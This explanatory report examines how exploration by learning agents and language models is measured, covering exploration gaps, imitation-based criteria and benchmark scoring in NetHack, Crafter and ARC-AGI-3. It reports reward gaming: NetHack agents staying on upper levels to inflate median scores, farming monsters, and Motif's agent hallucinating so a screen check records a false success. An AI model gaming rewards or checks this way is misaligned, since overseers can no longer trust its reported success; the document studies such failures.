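Using knowledge to collect reward is called *exploitation*. A score after further training reflects both exploration and exploitation, so an agent that explores well can still score poorly if it learns poorly from what it found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) removes the effect of learning by calculating the most reward a perfect exploiter could earn from everything the agent has seen so far.

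Let $R^*$ be the highest possible score, $R$ the agent's own score and $R^{\sigma}$ the score of the perfect exploiter. The points that the agent missed then split into two parts:

$$R^* - R = \underbrace{(R^* - R^{\sigma})}_{\text{exploration gap}} + \underbrace{(R^{\sigma} - R)}_{\text{exploitation gap}}.$$

The exploration gap is due entirely to missing information, since the perfect exploiter makes no mistakes with the information it has. The exploitation gap is what the agent gave up by not making the best use of what it knew, perhaps because it was exploring.

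In the paper's example, the best possible score is 15. The agent first follows the best route it knows, then tries an unfamiliar one.

| | Familiar route | Unfamiliar route |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score | 9 | 3 |
| Perfect exploiter's score | 9 | 12 |
| Exploration gap | 6 | 3 |
| Exploitation gap | 0 | 9 |

The agent's score falls from 9 to 3, but its exploration gap halves because it learns where more reward is by taking the unfamiliar route. The agent would seem to have got worse if we looked only at its score.

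Grams and colleagues applied this to 11 language models in grids of rooms and in mazes. Balls worth 1 to 10 points lay in random places, and an agent could collect at most three per episode. The researchers told the models to explore and find out about the balls. These are averages for some of the models in the grids of rooms.

| Agent | Own score | Perfect exploiter's score | Share of rooms visited |
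|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 88% |
| Mistral Large | 13.9 | 19.2 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.9 | 16.1 | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 | 15.0 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4 | 14.2 | 54% |
| Random agent | 3.1 | 14.2 | 69% |

GPT-4o scored more than three times as much as the random agent, but a perfect exploiter could have earned the same score using what either agent discovered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro but discovered less. Only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro had clearly smaller exploration gaps than the random agent. Models that did better on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, tended to explore better. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models explore.

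The instructions could change a model's score without changing how well it explored. When the researchers told Mistral Large to explore but did not mention the balls, its exploration gap stayed about the same while its score fell.

Using a perfect exploiter requires calculating the best possible use of the agent's experience, which is feasible in a small grid with fixed rules but not in most games. Grams and colleagues tried using a language model as the exploiter instead and found the results unreliable. The method also still relies on the designer's reward, so finding an empty room does nothing to reduce the exploration gap, even if the room would matter for another task.

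### Reproducing experience the agent never had

Viteri and colleagues also remove the later task. Their criterion is whether one policy's history is enough to reproduce another's. They call a possible set of rules for the environment a *world*, and the agent does not know which world it is in.

Suppose policy $\pi$ has produced a history of $t$ steps, and we want to use it to imitate a history of $n$ steps under policy $\rho$. A *decoder* $G$ takes the first history and produces an imitation of the second, with the help of random numbers if necessary. It has to use the same procedure in every world. The error of the best decoder is

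$$\delta = \inf_{G}\,\sup_{Q}\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(G(H^{\pi}_{t,Q}),\, H^{\rho}_{n,Q}\big),$$

where $H^{\pi}_{t,Q}$ is the probability distribution of histories under $\pi$ in world $Q$. The distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The formula finds the decoder whose error is smallest in the world where it does worst. Policy $\pi$ explores at least as well as $\rho$ if, for every $n$, this error gets as close to zero as we like when $\pi$'s history is long enough. If the reverse is not true, $\pi$ explores strictly better.

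In the alarm environment, the agent starts by either inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or playing with its display. Display readings and alarm readings then alternate. If the agent plays, it chooses which of two digits the display shows, and the machine picks one of two colours at random.

A decoder can use the inspecting agent's history to imitate the playing agent's, by copying the alarm readings and generating the display from its known rule. It cannot use the playing agent's history to imitate the inspecting agent's. Suppose the playing agent has heard nothing for 1,000 steps. This history fits both a world where the alarm never rings and one where it rings at step 2,000, so a decoder must give each answer with the same probability in both worlds. The correct answers are opposite, so its error is at least 1/2 in one of the two worlds. Tossing a coin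 gives an error of exactly 1/2. If an agent inspects with probability $s$, its error is $(1-s)/2$, however long it waits.

This standard is demanding because it depends on the worst case. Viteri and colleagues give a probability of 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, and make each later ringing time half as likely as the one before. After ten alarm readings without a ring, an agent can then put the chance of a later ring at 1 in 1,025. If the standard instead averaged errors over the possible worlds, playing would eventually be as good as inspecting.

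### Which rewards lead the agent to inspect

Three familiar rewards favour playing. The table compares what an agent earns from each. The count-bonus totals were calculated for this report using the paper's formula.

| Reward | After inspecting | While playing |
|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, total over 100 readings | At most 20.4 | About 30 |
| Expected surprise per display reading | 0 bits | 1 bit |
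| Average empowerment per step | 0 bits | 0.5 bits |

The count bonus favours playing because the display goes blank after inspection, so nearly every reading from then on is a zero.

Playing yields more surprise than inspecting because the colour is random, as with the noisy television. The first reading gives two bits of expected surprise in either mode. After that, the playing agent gets one bit from every display reading, while the inspecting agent gets none. The alarm readings don't offset this difference, because they surprise an agent less once it knows whether the alarm will ring.

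Playing scores higher on empowerment than inspecting because the agent controls the digit while it plays and permanently loses that control if it inspects. During play, it has one bit of influence over each display reading and none over the alarm, for an average of half a bit per step.

Information gain works better because it counts only what the agent learns about which world it is in, and the colours carry no information about that. The following totals, calculated from the paper's odds, show the expected information gained so far.

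| Point in time | Inspecting | Playing |
|---|---|---|
| After the first action | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| After one alarm reading | 1.50 bits | 0.81 bits |
| After two alarm readings | 1.75 bits | 1.30 bits |
| In the limit | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The inspecting agent has gained more information at every finite time, so its total is higher whenever the researcher stops counting at a fixed time or discounts later rewards. Without a time limit or discounting, the two policies tie, and an agent that maximises total information gain might choose either. Viteri and colleagues prove that such a tie cannot happen if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a probability above zero, because a policy that explores strictly better then always has a higher total.

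Rewarding even coverage of states has a similar weakness to the count bonus. In a separate example with three states, one action reveals an unknown fact about the environment. Every policy that maximises the entropy of its visits ignores that action and settles in a randomly chosen state, so the agent covers the states evenly across runs without learning anything.

A high intrinsic return therefore does not prove that an agent explored well, even when the optimisation was perfect. A high game score does not prove it either, because the winner depends on what the designer awards points for. The playing agent would win if each lit display earned a point, but the inspecting agent would win if points were awarded for saying at the start whether the alarm will ring. A researcher therefore needs separate evidence about what the agent's experience reveals.

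### Limits of the criterion

A real agent, unlike the perfect optimisers in these proofs, tries many things while it learns, so its training history may contain evidence that its final policy would never collect. For example, a curious agent could inspect the machine early in training and only later settle on playing.

Viteri and colleagues also propose a score that starts at 1 and subtracts a weighted sum of the errors in imitating a long list of other policies. The score always rises when exploration strictly improves, but they prove that no general procedure can calculate it in every case. In 18 of 22 small test environments, a simplified version led to lower imitation error than a reward for changes in belief. It tied in two and lost in two. They designed this comparison after looking at the cases, and an earlier benchmark with a pass mark set in advance produced no wins. They do not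 claim that their score is better in general.

Sometimes no policy explores best. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two unknown bits, where the first action reveals one bit and hides the other for good. An agent that reads the first bit with probability $s$ has an error of $(1-s)/2$ for that bit and $s/2$ for the other, so it can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Their score can still be used to choose a policy, but the result depends on how much weight each bit gets. Someone has to set those weights, much as a benchmark designer has to choose tasks.

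## Games whose scoring separates points from progress

Game designers also set such weights when they decide what earns points. In the corridor with coins, just moving the coins reversed the ranking of two agents. Three games that researchers use as tests also differ in what they reward. NetHack awards points for many things besides getting further in the game, Crafter counts each achievement once per episode, and ARC-AGI-3 gives credit only for finishing levels in few actions.

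### NetHack and the agents that stayed upstairs

In NetHack, the player descends through about 50 levels of a dungeon, fetches an amulet and climbs back out, which players call ascending. Each game generates a new dungeon, and a player whose character dies has to start again. According to *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), players earn points by killing monsters, identifying objects, eating, collecting gold and items, and ascending.

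NetHack's score is only loosely connected to winning. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) gives 12,200 as the lowest score with which a player can ascend, or win the game, while winning human games average 6.98 million. Some experts try to ascend with as few points as possible.

The NetHack Challenge was a competition for hand-written programs and trained neural networks. The organisers ranked agents by number of ascensions and then by median score. No agent ascended, so the median decided the ranking. Each agent had to play a rotating set of characters, some much weaker than others, and teams could raise the median most by protecting the weak ones. Some did this by keeping their agents on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. Hambro and colleagues found signs that two neural entries stayed on the first level. One of these was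 the winner of the neural track, which got most of its points from fighting monsters.

A median favours agents that score steadily without progressing. Suppose one agent stays on the first level and scores 2,000 in every game. Another goes deeper, dying early with 500 points in 60% of its games and reaching level 10 with 30,000 points in the other 40%. The first agent has the higher median (2,000 against 500), but the second has the higher mean (12,300 against 2,000) and sees far more of the dungeon.

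Many agents also starved, and Hambro and colleagues think this was partly because agents that stayed upstairs instead of exploring ran out of food. The winning agent's median score was 5,300, just above what NetHack players consider a beginner's score. The organisers concluded that many teams had raised their scores "at the expense of progressing" into the dungeon, and recommended a new measure for future contests.

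The teams knew that the organisers would rank them by score, so their agents show how selecting methods by score can affect behaviour. A pure exploration agent doesn't have the incentive of a higher score to stay on the upper levels, but it could still score lower than an agent that stays there.

According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the research version of the game, the older program BotHack gained experience levels and items by creating and killing large numbers of monsters called black puddings. NetHack's developers later disabled this strategy.

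### Motif and a reward based on knowledge

Reinforcement learning agents can also earn NetHack points by rushing downstairs, because reaching a new level adds to the score and gives them new gold to collect. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) found that an agent trained on the score rushed down before it was strong enough for the monsters below. An agent trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward got a higher score.

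Their method, Motif, gets its reward from a language model's opinions. NetHack shows a short text message on 10 to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, pairs of these messages and asked which one indicated better play. They then trained a network $r$ to assign each message a value, so that the probability of preferring message $m_1$ to message $m_2$ is

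$$P(m_1 \succ m_2) = \frac{e^{r(m_1)}}{e^{r(m_1)} + e^{r(m_2)}}.$$

The agent receives this value divided by the cube of the number of times $N(m)$ the message has appeared in the current episode:

$$i_t = \mathbf{1}[r(m) \ge \varepsilon]\,\frac{r(m)}{N(m)^3}.$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ removes the lower half of the values. If the count includes the current message, the agent gets an eighth of the first reward when a message appears a second time and a twenty-seventh when it appears a third time. Repeating one message forever would add only about 20% to the first reward, so it is much harder for the agent to build up this reward by repetition than to build up the game's points.

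Motif's division by $N(m)$ resembles a count bonus, but a message the agent has never seen still earns no reward if the language model rates it low. Llama 2 had learned about NetHack from its training text, and it rated messages about opening doors, finding hidden passages, going downstairs and killing monsters highly. The agent could therefore get a reward for opening a door before it had ever found anything behind one.

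Klissarov and colleagues also tested a version that gave every message the same value, which is closer to a plain novelty bonus. It was not competitive with Motif. RND, E3B and NovelD, another novelty bonus, did not significantly improve on the agent trained on the score. But Motif still needed the counts, because without them its agent got stuck in loops, pursuing objects it had no action to use.

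Motif was not entirely independent of the score either. The researchers normally instructed Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters or collecting gold. The messages also came from games played by agents training on the score. When the researchers removed the hints about good play from the instructions, Motif still did well but scored lower. Its success is therefore good evidence that knowledge of a game can replace the score as a training signal, but weak evidence that curiosity can.

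The agent trained on Motif's reward alone got its higher score by killing more monsters, gaining more experience and staying alive longer, not by exploring the dungeon faster. It also behaved more like a person in one respect: it killed its own pet in 33.4% of games, compared with 99.4% for the agent trained on the score. Killing the pet earns points and leaves more monsters for the agent to kill for points.

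### Success by hallucination

Klissarov and colleagues then set a task that seemed to require deep exploration. The agent received a reward for finding the oracle, a character who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on this reward alone, or with the usual novelty bonuses added, made no meaningful progress. With Motif's reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games.

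However, the agent almost never went past the first level. It had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which makes the character hallucinate. To a hallucinating character, monsters keep changing appearance. If the agent then survived near a monster without attacking it, the monster might eventually look like the oracle. The software checked only what appeared on the screen, so it recorded a success.

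Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because the behaviour arose only when the agent trained on both rewards together. Motif's reward taught it to survive and fight, and the flawed task reward encouraged this use of those skills. Rewording the instructions to Llama 2, with almost no change in meaning, produced an agent that went down to look for the real oracle. Motif also solved, though less often, a corrected version of the task in which success during a hallucination did not count. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the case among 26 surprising results from machine learning.

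A record of the levels the agent visited would have shown that it had not explored five levels down, although a success rate of 30% would normally suggest that it had.

### BALROG's measure of progress

In BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on six games, Paglieri and colleagues replaced NetHack's score with a measure that uses such records. They argue that the score does not capture real progress, since winning scores range from a few hundred thousand points to several million.

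Their measure uses a large set of games played by people. For each dungeon level $d$, they calculated the share of players reaching it who went on to win, $p_D(d)$. They did the same for each experience level $x$, which gives $p_X(x)$. An agent's progress is the larger of the two:

$$\text{progress} = \max\big(p_D(d),\, p_X(x)\big).$$

The starting levels count as 0% and ascending counts as 100%. Collecting more gold no longer helps, and killing monsters helps only if it raises the character's experience level. The measure also gives little credit for surviving near the entrance. In the original 2024 tests, the best model averaged about 1.6%, though those models are now old.

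The measure also has weaknesses. An agent that runs straight down to level 10 gets the same credit for depth as a person who reaches it, though the person has usually become strong enough to survive there and the agent may die on its next turn. An agent can also gain experience by repeatedly fighting the same kinds of monsters, as BotHack did with its puddings. Neither depth nor experience measures how much of each level the agent explored.

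### Crafter's list of achievements

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter partly to test agents that train without extrinsic reward. The game has 22 achievements, such as drinking water, placing a table and collecting a diamond. An agent gets a million steps, and the researcher records the share of its training episodes in which it unlocked each achievement at least once. If $s_i$ is this success rate in percent, the Crafter score is

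$$S = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\ln(1+s_i)\Big) - 1.$$

This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero does not reduce the score to zero. It gives much more weight to rare achievements than an ordinary average does. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the sum, while raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95% adds only about 0.05.

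The usual reward is simpler, with 1 point per achievement in each episode and small changes for health. Hafner reported both measures.

| Player | Training reward | Crafter score | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | Extrinsic | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| PPO | Extrinsic | 4.6% | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | Extrinsic | 4.3% | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore | Intrinsic only | 2.1% | 2.1 |
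| RND | Intrinsic only | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random agent | None | 1.6% | 2.1 |

RND beats the random agent on the Crafter score but has a lower return. Timing could be part of the reason, since Hafner calculated the return from the last 100,000 steps and the score from all of training. But the random agent also ranks higher over all of training when the published success rates are added up, with about 2.3 achievements unlocked per episode compared with about 1.9 for RND.

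Most of this difference comes from the achievement for waking up, which the random agent earned in 93.6% of its episodes and RND in 7.8%. Without that achievement, RND leads by about 1.8 to 1.3. RND drank water in 52.1% of episodes, against 9.3% for the random agent, and occasionally collected coal or placed a furnace, which the random agent practically never did. The geometric mean reflects these discoveries better than the return because it gives the random agent little extra credit for doing something easy very often.

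RND's gain over random play was still only about 5% of DreamerV2's. The human experts are a much less direct comparison because they had instructions and several hours of practice. Even so, they collected a diamond in only 12% of their games.

As in Atari games, longer survival can also raise the score of an agent that explores no faster.

Later agents have got further with more training or more information. Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, and it occasionally made iron tools, which no agent managed within the standard million steps. Paglieri and colleagues found that leading language models made fair progress in Crafter in 2024 without training in the game, although the models were given its rules. *CrafterDojo* (2025) recommends Crafter for quick checks of new methods and compares its role to that of MNIST, a classic dataset of handwritten digits.

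### ARC-AGI-3 and efficient discovery

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to find out how each game works and how to win. Each screen is a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. An agent can use up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last action. Nothing changes between turns. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists exploration as one of four abilities the games test, along with modelling, choosing goals, and planning and carrying out actions.

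The foundation measures how many actions an agent needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the baseline $h_l$ is a middling result among those who finished it, such as third place out of five. If the agent finishes in $a_l$ actions, its score for the level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \Big(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\Big)^2\right).$$

This follows the foundation's written description, although its printed equation applies the limit before squaring. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels have more weight. In a five-level game, the first level counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent's score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it finished.

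Luck contributes very little. The foundation ran random agents for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the introductory one. Agents also can't farm points. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that an agent can't return to a level it has finished, and that restarting its current level counts as an action.

Scores rose from below 1% to 100% within nine months. In March 2026, the best model in the foundation's official test scored 0.50%. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard test software and up to 99.9% with software that kept its earlier reasoning between turns. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in December,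 also with software that kept its earlier reasoning. Tufa Labs won a separate competition, whose winning programs run offline, with a score of 72.56%.

### Does ARC-AGI-3 measure exploration?

The score only partly measures exploration, because it counts every action in the same way. Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. One agent spends 30 actions finding out how the game works and then wins in 10. Another understands the game after 5 actions but takes 35 more to win. Both need 40 actions and score 25%, although the first was slow to explore and the second was slow to carry out its plan.

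Exploring thoroughly can lower the score, because an agent that already knows how to win loses credit for every extra action it takes to test another object. Thinking doesn't reduce the score, so an agent with a good model of the game can try out plans in that model instead of in the game.

Memory also makes a large difference to scores. At the same level of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one kind of test software and 98.6% with the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar gain for an earlier model, GPT-5.6, when it kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it inside a larger agent system. Better memory may help an agent choose what to explore, but it also helps the agent plan, and the score does not separate these two effects.

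Some of the difficulty was visual. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games that keep the original logic as closely as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% in the official test in March, finished every level of all five, with a median of 24 steps per level, compared with 23 for people. The comparison is rough because the official test used harder games, but it suggests that a model that can discover rules in text may fail to do so on a grid.

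The foundation tried to limit the role of prior knowledge by keeping words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games and relying on basic ideas such as objects, shapes and simple physics. People and language models still bring a great deal of prior knowledge to the games. The foundation also found that software written with three of the public games in mind raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one public game but left it at 0% in another.

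The test is especially unsuited to a curious agent that starts from scratch. The foundation stops an agent after about five times the human number of actions, when it could score only about 4% for the level. One of the longer levels takes a person about 50 actions, so the agent would get about 250, compared with the million steps RND had in Crafter.

### Four properties of a test game

These designs differ in four properties that affect what a score can show about exploration.

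| | NetHack score | BALROG progress | Crafter score | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an agent farm it? | Yes | Partly, through experience | Not within an episode | No |
| Does it require new states? | No | For depth only | Yes, in each episode | Yes, but extra exploring costs credit |
| Can randomness attract a curious agent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Is an independent check possible? | Yes, levels visited | Yes, area explored within levels | Yes, positions and map | Yes, states visited |

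ARC-AGI-3 prevents farming better than Crafter does, but preventing farming doesn't necessarily make a score a measure of exploration. Crafter gives credit for discoveries that don't lead to further progress, such as eating a plant. This makes it the better test of broad exploration, even though its designer chose which discoveries count.

Randomness in these games affects the agent more than the measure. BALROG changed the measure for NetHack but left the game just as unpredictable, and hallucination in the game could act much like the noisy television for an agent that seeks prediction error. Crafter adds visual noise to the screen at night. Nobody has shown that this noise held back RND in Hafner's test, but a researcher could check by removing it. The ARC-AGI-3 games advance only when the agent acts, and the foundation tests whether replaying a recorded series of actions produces the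 same result, so a curious agent should find few sources of endless surprise there.

Independent checks are possible in all three games, but they take extra work. Crafter's software can report the agent's position and a map of the world, which the agent does not see. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation builds a graph of the states a player can reach in a level, so it could report what share of them an agent visited. Outside researchers could do the same for the 25 public games, which have 183 levels according to *Schema* (2026), but they would have to decide which states count as different. In the first level of one game, the graph repeats states three times because the player has three lives, so an agent could raise its coverage by losing a life and going through the same states again.
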